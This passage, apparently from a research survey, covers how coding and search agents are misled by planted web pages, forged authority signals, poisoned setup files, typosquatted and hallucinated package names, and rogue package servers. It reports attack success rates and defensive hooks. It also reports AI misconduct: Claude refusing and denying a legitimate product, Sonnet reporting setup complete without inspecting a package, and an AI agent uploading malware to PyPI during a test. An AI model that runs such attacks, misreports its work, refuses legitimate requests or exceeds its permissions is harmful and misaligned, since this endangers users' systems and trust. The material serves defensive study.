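1. The agent tries to save a manifest or to run an install command that names a version.
2. Before the harness carries out the request, it passes the content to YUL.
3. YUL looks up each package's latest release in the registry.
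4. If a package doesn't exist, or if the declaration rules out its latest release, YUL blocks the request. It then returns a message with the correct version, or a request to choose a real package.
5. The agent tries again, and YUL repeats the check.

For instance, if the agent requests version 1.26.4 of numpy, a Python library for numerical work, YUL tells it to use 2.5.4. With YUL installed, Opus again wrote outdated versions in 42 runs, but ended with the latest release in 39 of them (93%). DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54 (96%). The failures included manifest entries that YUL couldn't parse and a deliberate choice of an older version for compatibility.

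In 11 runs, DeepSeek treated YUL's message as a possible prompt injection because the message recommended releases that came out after the model's training. DeepSeek usually accepted the message in the end, sometimes after checking the official source, but in one run its reasoning included "v7 doesn't exist" and it did not correct the mistake. Opus did not treat the message as suspicious, probably because Claude Code instructs the model to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user. OpenCode returned the same text as an ordinary tool error, without indicating its source.

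A more basic weakness of YUL is that the latest release can be the dangerous one. A rule of always using the newest version would have pushed agents towards the malicious litellm release while it was the latest. Adding the three-day delay that GitHub's update service uses would probably preserve most of YUL's benefit, since the versions a model learned about in training are usually far more than three days old.

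### Copying flawed code that is in view

An agent may know the secure method and still copy an insecure one. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 places in real C and C++ projects where developers had once fixed a memory-safety bug. Each test removed the code there and asked agents to write it again from a description.

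Every task came in two versions that differed only in similar code elsewhere in the project. That code was secure in one version, and in the other it lacked a safeguard, such as a check that data fits into the space reserved for it. The researchers then ran an input known to trigger the original bug.

All five models wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The average drop was 35.4 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

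The effect was much smaller when the agents didn't need the existing code. In a second experiment, three models wrote new web applications in folders next to unrelated, finished ones. On average, the share of applications that were both correct and secure was 4.4 points higher with secure neighbours than when the models worked alone, and 3.4 points lower with insecure neighbours, a gap of 7.8 points.

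Warnings helped only partly. In the C and C++ tasks, telling agents to be careful with existing code, or to follow good security practice, still left gaps of 11 to 32 points. Telling them to follow the project's style, a reasonable request, widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. In the web tasks, the warning about existing code also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, without getting better at telling good code from bad.

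When the researchers asked three of the models to review their own vulnerable code, the models identified the specific bug in 69.9% of cases, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the errors. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similar flawed code in 76.5% of cases. A model's account of its own reasons may be unreliable, but here it agrees with the controlled comparison. The agents seldom told the user about the flaws unprompted. Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in 11.8% of its final messages on vulnerable code, and three of the five models never did.

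YUL's figures mainly concern what models learned in training, and those of Sun and colleagues concern code already in the project, so neither study directly measures the effect of web tutorials. But an agent reads a tutorial, like project code, shortly before writing its own code, so some copying seems likely.

The size of the effect is much harder to guess. An agent has a reason to match the project it is working on but not a stranger's blog, so it may copy less from the blog. But it often opens a tutorial because it doesn't know how to do the task, and Sun and colleagues found far more copying when the agent needed the existing code.

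Sun and colleagues suggest adding a review stage after the agent writes its code. Their results indicate that this would catch many copied flaws, since the models can often recognise them. For example, a model whose training covered missing size checks can find one in its own code. Review would do less about advice that went out of date after the model's training. If the payment company began signing its messages last month, the model cannot detect that the shop's code should check the signature unless it reads the current manual.

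## How models weigh unreliable and conflicting sources

An agent that opens several pages may find that they disagree. For example, the payment company's manual requires checking the signature on every message, a blog post leaves the step out, and a forum answer describes it as optional. How the agent chooses between them affects the second factor in the risk per task, the chance that it relies on a bad page after opening it. Researchers can measure this factor fairly directly by giving an agent a bad page and reading its answer.

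An agent usually has only the text in its context window to judge a source by. It can look at who seems to have published a page, when, and in what style. It can also compare the page with other pages and with what the model learned in training. All of these clues help somewhat, but most are easy to fake.

### Names, dates and style

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about a single fact, such as a person's nationality. The people and the sources named above the tables were fictional, so the models couldn't know the right answer or any source's track record. Eleven of the models favoured both government bodies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the models applied it based on the name alone, so an attacker could exploit it by choosing an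 official-sounding name.

A real news outlet's name can outweigh what a page contains. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had twelve models choose among three news articles on each of 3,855 events. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably shifted the choices, and telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference. Web addresses mostly had the same effect as the names they resembled, and Khan and colleagues warn that this could help impersonators. In the payment example, the criminal could put the company's name in his blog's address, and the agent would have to notice that the company doesn't own that address.

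Dates are even easier to fake. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 search results, then added invented dates and asked again. They dated the lowest result 2025 and each result above it one year earlier, back to 1926 for the top one. Every model moved newer-looking results up. In the worst case, the top ten became 4.8 years newer on average. Completely reversing the list would have made them 90 years newer, so the average effect was small, although one result moved 95 places. The models were also old, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and their contemporaries. Still, website owners already make trivial edits to reset a page's "last updated" date, which may mislead an agent that checks dates to avoid stale advice.

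Attackers can now use a language model to write a false page in whatever style they want, which used to take some effort. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested how much a scientific style persuades models. They showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same figure. In some versions, the source that disagreed with the rest described a sensible method but gave statistics that the method couldn't have produced. For example, an analyst claimed to know customer retention to within 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400, when the real margin would be about two points. Adding impossible statistics made the source more persuasive, by about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

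When the models reviewed the retention claim by itself, all six identified this flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat they mostly overlooked it, and noticing it didn't always stop them from relying on the claim. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the range suspicious but then wrote "Give significant weight to Andre's quantitative analysis despite the suspiciously tight CI" (confidence interval). It leaned towards an estimate of 52–55%, much closer to Andre's 49% than to the other sources' roughly 82%.

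Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models tested, seems to be an exception to Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that prompts telling models to check the numbers produce only blanket distrust. They measured reliance on a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst). A prompt to verify the statistics cut Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible figures from 0.67 to 0.43, but its reliance on valid ones only from 0.68 to 0.63. The other models distinguished between the two much less, or not at all.

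### Agreement with other pages and with memory

Comparing several pages works as a check if the pages are independent. On the web they often aren't, because people copy tutorials from each other. The same install command on five blogs may come from one person's mistake.

Models don't reliably discount repeated claims from the same source. When Schuster and colleagues showed a table from a social media account twice and a conflicting government table once, all 13 models switched to the social media version, even though both copies came from the same account. When two accounts appeared above a single copy of the table, the models mostly stayed with the government version. So the repeated text mattered more than the number of accounts behind it. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough. Training one small model further and adding a prompt about credibility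 reduced the effect by up to 79.2%.

Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, found a similar weakness in ten search agents, which became worse at recognising false evidence as it grew more plausible and as more pages supported it. Letting the agents search for themselves made them more likely to reject the false claim in the end, but no better at recognising bad evidence. Warning prompts led them to check more, but they seldom dropped a claim they had already accepted. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a finding that even true evidence, when it is distracting, lowers search agents' accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average.

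A model can also compare a page with its own memory. According to Schuster and colleagues, research on conflicting information began with cases where documents contradicted a model's memory, and earlier studies found that models tend to prefer text that agrees with what they already know. This preference should offer some protection against false claims about a well-known library. It doesn't help with products released after training, and it can lead a model to reject true information, as DeepSeek did with a new release in Sharma and colleagues' tests.

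### One bad page among real results

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested working search agents, which face all of these clues at once. The paper cites a real case as motivation, in which ChatGPT's search returned a scam page on GitHub and ChatGPT drew on it to write code for a developer. The code exposed his private key, a secret that works like a password, and he lost about $2,500. Anyone can publish on GitHub, so the familiar address did not mean the page was safe.

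To estimate how common poor pages are, Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write queries for 1,000 invented users and collected up to ten Google results for each. GPT-4.1 then judged 380 of the 8,933 pages (4.3%) to be probable content farms or similarly low in credibility. If search results were independent of each other, the chance that a list of five includes at least one such page would be:

1 − (1 − 0.043)^5 ≈ 0.20

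Poor pages probably cluster around certain topics, in which case fewer than 20% of searches would return one and some would return several. Most content farms are also shallow and full of advertising, so they are more often a nuisance than a danger. The 20% figure therefore can't be used as the chance of encountering a harmful page, which is the first factor in the risk per task.

The main test fixed that factor at 1. It had 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks, which were advertising, bias, harmful advice, injected instructions and misinformation. Each case paired a harmless question with a page that a language model had written to lead the agent to a particular bad answer. The agent's first search returned five real results with the bad page added at the end. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the final answer contained the bad outcome, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. Its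 judgments agreed with those of two human reviewers on 96% and 98% of a sample.

Dong and colleagues used 17 models, released between January and October 2025, in three kinds of agent. The first, a search workflow, searches for the user's exact words and gives the results to the model. The second, tool calling, lets the model write its own queries and search up to three times. The third, deep research, splits the question into parts, searches for each, and reviews the results before answering.

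The average attack success rate over all 17 models was 63.1% for the search workflow and 49.3% for tool calling. The deep research test covered only five models, so the table compares those five across all three designs.

| Model (release) | Search workflow | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025) | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (May 2025) | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
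| Qwen3-32B (May 2025) | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5-mini (August 2025) | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| Average | 68.6% | 56.8% | 38.9% |

GPT-4.1-mini had the highest rate in the study, at 90.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling had the lowest, at 4.6%, followed by GPT-5 at 5.0%. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the design of the agent, at least among these models.

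Deep research seems to help mainly because it searches more. With tool calling, GPT-4.1-mini tended to stop early, and its rate stayed at about 74% even when it was allowed nine searches. When Dong and colleagues forced it to make all nine, the rate fell to 36.7%, below the 46.2% for deep research with the same number of searches. But the bad page appeared only in the first search, so every later search returned only real results. An attacker who publishes several pages could remove that advantage.

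Misinformation was the most effective of the five risks. In the search workflow it succeeded in 73% of runs on average, compared with 65% for advertising, 62% for bias, 59% for harmful advice and 55% for injected instructions. The gap between misinformation and injected instructions was wider for GPT-5, which repeated misinformation in 35.6% of runs but followed injected instructions in only 5.0%. A model can learn to ignore instructions on a web page, but it can't disregard all of the page's claims because it searches the web to find that kind of information.

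These rates are better for comparing models than for estimating failures in daily use. Dong and colleagues kept a case only if it misled Qwen3-8B, and ended up with 300 of 2,590 drafts. But they also made the test easier by placing the bad page last and not asking for persuasive writing. Moving the page to the top of the list raised GPT-4.1-mini's rate to 94.6%. Ordinary search results had a much smaller effect. In a separate trial, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without web search, and its answer changed in only 46 cases, mostly towards accepting risky treatments.

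### Recognising a bad page and using it anyway

Dong and colleagues found that the simplest defence, reminding the agent that some websites are unreliable, made little difference. Having GPT-4.1-mini screen the pages before the agent saw them cut the attack success rate by about half.

GPT-4.1-mini caught 44.2% of the bad pages when its only job was to screen them, but as an agent in the search workflow it avoided the bad answer in fewer than 10% of runs. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap. Sun and colleagues found something similar with code, where models could identify most of the flaws they had just copied. But the gap explains only part of the failure, since GPT-4.1-mini missed more than half of the bad pages even as a screener. The pages it caught were mostly poorly disguised, so it would probably do worse against a careful attacker.

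GPT-5-mini did much better as an agent, and Dong and colleagues examined summaries of its reasoning from 842 runs to find out why. The attack succeeded in 106 of the 715 runs (15%) where the summary discussed the credibility of sources, compared with 44 of the 127 (35%) where it didn't. Runs with a warning about the bad page itself did no better than the rest. The attack succeeded in 19% of them, compared with 14% of the runs without such a warning.

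They also report that the attack succeeded in 151 of the 178 runs in which GPT-5-mini didn't reflect on its search results, and treat this as evidence that reflection protects the model. The figure is probably a mistake, because it would bring the total to 274 successful attacks, while their other two counts of the same 842 runs both give 150. If the successes and failures in that row were swapped by accident, correcting them brings the total to 150 and removes the apparent benefit of reflection.

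Users may not notice the difference either. With tool calling, an automated rater scored the answers 92.2 out of 100 for apparent helpfulness when the bad page was present and 91.4 when it wasn't.

### Planting claims for agents to repeat

Companies already tune their web pages so that AI systems will mention them, a practice called generative engine optimisation. The same methods can spread false claims. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted pages could make a search agent recommend a product or service that doesn't exist.

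The study used 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and each had an invented product to promote. Thirteen models, released between autumn 2025 and May 2026, answered every question once with clean search results and once under each of six attacks, for a total of 4,004 cases, 572 of them clean. No model recommended the invented product in a clean run.

| What the attacker plants | Average success, 13 models | Highest for any model |
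|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the agent | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 1 page: 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search summary of a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page from a fake authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A fake authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The success rate averaged 13.4% across all six attacks, ranging from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. As in the SafeSearch tests, false evidence worked better than instructions. The same hidden text fields misled Gemini 3 Flash in 2.3% of cases when they contained an instruction and 18.2% when they contained a made-up finding.

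Chen and colleagues then varied the number and position of the planted pages for Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three, when the pages were worded differently but appeared to agree. Adding copies of a single fake authority's page made almost no difference. Rank made little difference either. Three agreeing pages succeeded in 77.3% of cases at the top of the results, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom, and chance could explain the variation.

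The result for copies seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues, who found that simple repetition swayed models. But the models they tested were older, had to choose between two answers, and couldn't search. A newer search agent may well discount an exact copy. That would delay an attacker only briefly, because a language model can reword a page in a few seconds.

A defence prompt told the agent to check where pages came from, treat web content as potentially hostile, and find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. It reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. However, three planted pages can appear to satisfy the rule about independent sources. With the prompt in place, three agreeing pages still misled Gemini 3 Flash in 54.5% of cases.

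The harness also affected the results. Running the models in OpenClaw's default setup reduced the overall rate for DeepSeek and MiniMax, but Gemini 3 Flash's rate for the fake authority rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. Chen and colleagues didn't establish which part of the setup caused these changes. A company that tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another could therefore badly misjudge its safety.

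### How far a planted claim reaches

Most planted claims probably have little effect. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker's pages had already reached the search results, which takes work on the real web. The pages also appeared only in searches for the targeted question and closely related ones. When an attack failed, the agent's answer was usually about the same as it would have been without the attack. The main exception was the set of pages that cited each other. In 15.0% of the cases where the agent did not recommend the invented product, these pages still noticeably shifted its answer towards the product.

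Once an agent has read a planted page, though, even a small amount of misleading material can put a false conclusion into its final report. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found this in tests of six combinations of open-source research agent and model, and a closed commercial system behaved much like them. The misleading documents varied in style and in the authority of their supposed publisher. When asked to check the documents, other models had consistently classified them as misleading.

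A local effect may also be enough for an attacker. The criminal in the payment example needs to influence the answer to only one question, how to install the library, whereas someone trying to change public opinion has to influence answers to thousands. If few people have written about that library, his three pages may make up most of what an agent finds.

### When the recommendation is an install command

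Chen and colleagues also ran a small test of whether false claims could lead models to recommend an installation. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, the two most resistant models in the main test, which OpenClaw skill (an add-on that equips an agent for a particular kind of task) to install for ten high-stakes jobs. Three planted pages recommended a skill that didn't exist.

GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented skill in all ten cases and supplied the exact install command. Claude refused in all ten. The same attack was tested on skills for OpenClaw and two other agent platforms, with six cases per platform. It succeeded in 17 of the 18 cases with GPT-5.4-mini, 16 with the larger GPT-5.5, and none with Claude.

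GPT-5.4-mini's 0.8% in the main test is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle new software. It averaged only 1.36 searches per question there, and Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT models rely on what they learned in training. This works well for a question about password managers, because the model can recommend established brands it learned about in training instead of an unknown one. It probably learned little about skills for a new platform, so the planted pages would have more influence on its answer.

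Claude's perfect score also has a drawback. With clean search results, Claude gave no useful answer in any of the ten OpenClaw cases, and in eight of them it denied that OpenClaw or a suitable skill was legitimate. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. Claude didn't reject the real product in three clean tests on another agent platform or in eight on ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw. Still, a developer who needs a real skill and is refused may well switch to a model that will install one.

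## Setup instructions that install the wrong software

When GPT-5.4-mini gave an install command for a skill that didn't exist, running the command would only have produced an error. A real attacker would first have published a package under that name, so the command would have fetched it from the registry and run the attacker's code.

No step in this chain checks whether the package is the one the user wanted. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) call this missing check the install gap, which existed before AI agents did.

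An install command can name the wrong package, as in the false blog post from the payment example or a tutorial that lists "azurecore" instead of the real package, azure-core.

Setup instructions can also name the right package but fetch it from the wrong source. pip's --extra-index-url option adds another server alongside PyPI. pip then checks both and installs the highest version it finds, so if the added server offers "version 99" of a popular package, pip installs that instead of the real one. Companies routinely use this option to install their own private packages. In December 2022, attackers exploited the same kind of mix-up against PyTorch, a machine-learning library, by publishing a malicious package on PyPI under the name of one of PyTorch's internal components. The package stole login keys from people who had run the standard install command.

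Finally, the line can specify a version with a known security hole. The package and the registry are both genuine, so checking the name and source won't reveal the problem.

### Twelve projects with a trap in each

Bagmar and Saraf built twelve small Python projects with working code and put one trap in each project's setup material, such as the README (the introductory file) or the list of required packages. They then asked agents to read the project files, install everything and check that the main module loads. The request didn't mention security, and nobody supervised the runs.

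The June 2026 tests covered nine pairings of harness and model. Claude Code ran Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and GitHub's Copilot CLI ran the same Opus and Sonnet models. Codex ran three GPT models, and Cursor chose its own model for each request. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

Bagmar and Saraf counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided it or flagged it before installing anything. They counted later warnings as failures because the package's code might already have run. They scored the runs mainly by checking what the agent had installed. Nobody had registered the misspelled names, so for those they checked whether the agent had tried to install them. They ran most traps ten times per pairing. The version trap and four of the name traps each used ten packages, with three runs per package.

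One trap came in two forms, so each pairing has thirteen results. On five of these, all the pairings performed about equally. They caught crude misspellings in the README in 268 of 270 runs and misspellings in the package list in all 270. They also caught every case where the README and the package list disagreed or an error message told them to install an unrelated package. But they installed the vulnerable version in all 270 runs.

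The table gives the share of runs in which each pairing caught the other eight attacks.

| Harness and model | Hyphen or dot changed | Misspelling with a cover story | 377 misspellings in one list | Private package from an untrusted server | Untrusted local server | Untrusted outside server | Server hidden in package list | Server set by build file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
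| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 60% | 50% | 100% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 77% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copilot, Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 90% |
| Copilot, Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 97% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-codex | 97% | 100% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
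| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 100% | 70% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Cursor, automatic choice | 7% | 43% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the four tests that covered many package names, the agents tried to install the attacker's package in 91 of 1,080 runs, or about 8%. In the four tests where the README or the package list named an untrusted server, they failed to catch the problem in 233 of 360 runs, or about 65%. Opus 4.8 accounted for half of the runs in which an agent caught it, so the failure rate for the other models was higher than 65%.

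The altered names that still fool agents are mostly those with changed punctuation. Each of the ten names with a changed hyphen or dot fooled at least one pairing, and ruamel.yaml, written without its dot, fooled agents in 12 of 27 runs. Four of the nine pairings caught a list of 377 misspellings in 20% of runs or fewer.

### Why agents miss bad sources

Bagmar and Saraf suspect that the difference comes from training. Misspelled package names appear often in security warnings, and models have seen the correct names many times. The --extra-index-url option is nearly always harmless. It appears in over 5,500 README files and 6,900 package lists on GitHub, so a model has mostly seen it in normal use. Their experiments don't test this hypothesis.

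Another reason, harder to fix, may be that the model lacks information specific to the user's employer. The name "tranformers" is plainly a misspelling of transformers, but the model probably never saw in training whether a certain server belongs to the employer. The project's documentation may be the only written record of this, and the attacker has edited it. Even a more knowledgeable model would have to investigate or ask.

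In the local-server test, Opus downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and read the code. It found that the package searched for environment variables (settings that programs inherit, often including passwords) with names containing KEY, TOKEN or SECRET and sent them to another address. On a run that Sonnet failed, it reported that setup was complete without ever opening the package.

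An agent can read the files and still miss the attack. In the build-file test, the README required users to run a setup command that quietly pointed pip at the attacker's server. Haiku often quoted the suspicious setting but mistook it for normal company infrastructure. Opus worked out that the setting would replace a package with one that had an implausibly high version number, and refused.

When an error message told the agents to install a package, they did consider where the instruction came from. They noticed that the package was in neither the README nor the package list, and refused to install it in all 90 runs. They seem to distrust program output but trust a project's own files by default, even though anyone who can get a change accepted can edit those files.

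### The same model in another harness

Moving a model to a different harness could reverse its result, and neither Claude Code nor Copilot was safer overall. Opus caught the local server in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in 9 of 30 in a larger, separate test of the same project in Copilot. Sonnet caught the outside server in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot. However, it caught the build-file attack in all 10 runs in Claude Code and none of 10 in Copilot.

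Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's result on the local server to its pause for approval before running a command, which they think gives the model time to act on its doubts. But all the runs were non-interactive, so nobody could approve anything. The two harnesses also give the model different standing instructions and tools. The experiment therefore shows that the harness matters, but not which part of it.

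The local server is also a debatable test. Developers often run a package server on their own machine, so an agent could reasonably take this one for legitimate, and Bagmar and Saraf left the trap out of a later experiment for that reason. The outside server doesn't have this problem, and the harness made at least as much difference there. Bagmar and Saraf attribute Copilot's success with the outside server to security guidance in its system prompt.

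The paper more convincingly explains why Sonnet caught 55 of 60 changed or disguised names in Copilot but only 37 of 60 in Claude Code. Claude Code tended to run the README's install line as written, while Copilot first wrote the names into a package list. An agent that has to read or write each name has a chance to notice that it is wrong, which fits the perfect score on misspellings in package lists.

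### Other package systems

Bagmar and Saraf repeated some of the tests on npm and on Cargo, the package system for the Rust language, with Opus and Sonnet in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Only Opus refused to install from an untrusted server, and only when it was an outside npm server. With a local npm server, and with Cargo, Opus installed the package and warned the user afterwards. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed it without a warning. The malicious npm package relied on an installation script, which npm 12 now blocks by default.

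They also asked Opus and GPT-5.5 to install 20 vulnerable package versions from each of PyPI, npm and Cargo. npm prints a security warning after it installs such a package. Opus passed the warning on to the user in all 20 cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in one. pip and Cargo print no warning, and neither model mentioned a vulnerability in any of those 40 cases. The models can describe these vulnerabilities when asked.

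Bagmar and Saraf estimate that about 155,000 public Python projects pin a vulnerable release of one of just 20 packages. They also cite Singla and colleagues, who examined 117,062 changes to projects' required packages and found that agents chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. So the problem also occurs outside laboratory tests, though in ordinary use agents do only modestly worse than people.

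### Asking the agent to be careful

Security prompts helped, but only against the danger they named. Bagmar and Saraf tested three such prompts on the Codex models, with 15 runs for each. Without a prompt, the models never caught the server hidden in the package list. They caught it in 33% of runs when told to "Be careful about security when setting things up," 87% when asked to verify names and sources, and 93% when given an explicit rule about servers other than PyPI.

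None of these prompts stopped any installation of a vulnerable version, but a prompt to check each version against known vulnerabilities did. With that prompt, Sonnet caught the bad version in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10 without it. A user who relies on prompts therefore has to list each kind of mistake in advance and keep the list up to date.

Asking for a security review after installation also helps in some cases. In another test, Sonnet installed the malicious package from the local server in all ten runs, then identified the problem every time when the user asked for "a quick security review". That is too late for a malicious package, because the code has run and may already have sent the passwords. A warning can still help with a vulnerable version, since the weakness does nothing until the program uses the affected part. Opus volunteered one after 28 of 30 installations in Claude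 Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot.

### A check before the installer runs

Because the models often know what to look for but look too late, Bagmar and Saraf wrote a program of about 400 lines that checks each installation in advance. Like YUL, it runs as a hook:

1. The agent asks to run a pip install command, and the harness passes the command to the hook first.
2. The hook extracts the package names, versions and servers. It also opens any package list that the command refers to, since a server can be hidden there.
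3. It compares each name with those of popular packages and flags near-misses, including changed hyphens and dots.
4. It asks PyPI whether the package exists and flags one whose first release is less than 30 days old.
5. It flags any server that isn't on a trusted list, and any setting that would redirect pip.
6. It looks up each requested version in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities, and flags the version if a fixed release is available.
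7. If it has flagged anything, it blocks the command and returns the reasons to the agent.

The hook stopped ten of the eleven attacks it was written for, including the vulnerable versions that all nine pairings had missed. It let through the package suggested by an error message, because that package is real and PyPI's records don't show whether it belongs in the project. The models had caught that attack every time, so the two defences complement each other.

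The score of ten out of eleven makes the hook look better than it is, since Bagmar and Saraf tested it on the attacks they had designed it to stop. The hook also checks only pip install commands, and there are other ways to install a Python package. In the published outline, it accepts any server address that contains a trusted name, so an attacker could get past it by including "pypi.org" in a longer address. Comparing the whole domain would prevent this.

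The name check also depends on which packages are on its list of popular ones. In the payment example, it would catch the criminal's one-letter change only if the list included the real library. The age check would also miss the fake package if the criminal had registered it more than 30 days earlier.

The name and source checks seem to raise a manageable number of false alarms. They flagged 5 of PyPI's 1,000 most-downloaded packages, such as tomli, which is one letter away from toml. But the existence check would flag all of a company's private packages, which aren't on PyPI, until someone added exceptions. Some developers will switch the hook off if they get too many false alarms.

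Registries can do some of this checking themselves. The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026) describes a firewall that GitHub launched in October 2026. It can block npm downloads based on malware reports, known vulnerabilities, installation scripts, a package's age, or its attestations, which are signed records of its build process. A check at the download stage should work however the agent phrases its command. Age rules are crude but can be very effective. According to Bagmar and Saraf, people downloaded the malicious litellm releases over 119,000 times in under three hours, so even a one-day wait would have prevented most of the damage.

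### Official files that name unclaimed packages

The attacker influences the README in these tests. Telling agents to prefer official sources, such as a company's own website, should reduce the risk but not eliminate it, because official files can contain bad install lines even when no one has tampered with them.

Alon Hertz and colleagues at Pandex, an Israeli startup, searched 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies, and found 8,265 llms.txt files, including the longer variant, llms-full.txt. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that 120 of these files pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. Each was on a different site, so about 1.9% of the domains had the problem.

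Other accounts of the study give different totals. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports 8,565 files and 237 bad references. Those 237 references could be spread across 120 files, since one file can contain several, but the two file totals can't both be right for the same search. The difference barely affects the percentages.

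The researchers then registered a few of the unclaimed names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server when run. The first contact came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server, and a few dozen more installations followed at other large companies and startups.

The packages also reported which programs had started the installation. The records identified Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research. Without these records, the result would be much weaker, because automated scanners also install new packages. The security company Sophos says another unclaimed package reached 15 real systems in about an hour. One was a security company's scanner that routinely installs packages from PyPI to analyse them.

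The attacker in that case was an AI agent, so agents can evidently exploit mistakes in documentation as well as be misled by them. During a test, Claude found a document that told developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. It created an email address, registered an account and uploaded malware to the real PyPI under the package's name.

The Pandex figures don't give a failure rate, because the published accounts don't include how many of the few dozen installations came from agents, or how many agents read the same lines without installing anything. The figures do show that real agents on company networks install packages from such files, which no laboratory test could establish.

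The official files were wrong without anyone needing to tamper with them. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes and AI-invented documentation as possible causes. Many publishers may never have read their own files. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 llms.txt files from across the web and found that plugins had generated two thirds of them.

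An attacker who finds an unclaimed name in such a file only needs to register it. *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026) reports that the researchers found a malicious npm package already registered by someone else in a case involving Clerk, a company that makes login software. Clerk's own instructions for agents included the install command.

Comparing the package name with the company's website would expose the false post in the payment example, but it doesn't help here because the wrong name is on the website. Checking whether the package exists works only until an attacker registers the name. After that, an age rule like Bagmar and Saraf's gives some protection, but for 30 days at most. The publisher can fix the problem permanently by correcting the file or registering the name.

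### Names that models invent

A model may also make up an unclaimed name from plausible parts and recommend it as a real package. Attackers can register such names and wait for someone to install them, which is known as slopsquatting. A check for misspellings would miss these names because they don't resemble the name of any real package.

Bar Lanyado showed early on that this could work. He asked several models 2,500 programming questions, and they repeatedly recommended a nonexistent package called "huggingface-cli". He published a harmless package under that name, and Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of those downloads probably came from scanners, for the reason the Sophos case illustrates, so the figure doesn't show how many developers took the advice.

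Spracklen and colleagues measured the problem on a much larger scale in a study for the USENIX security conference. Churchill (2026) reports in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* that they found 19.7% of the packages models named did not exist. Bagmar and Saraf put the number of different invented names in their catalogue at 205,000.

An attacker can't guess in advance a package name that a model invents only once, so the names worth registering are those that models keep repeating. *5 AI Coding Tools Invented the Same 127 Fake Packages* (2026), by the security vendor Secure.com, reports that a July 2026 paper tested five models and found 127 package names that all of them had invented. As of April, 53 of those names were still free to register.

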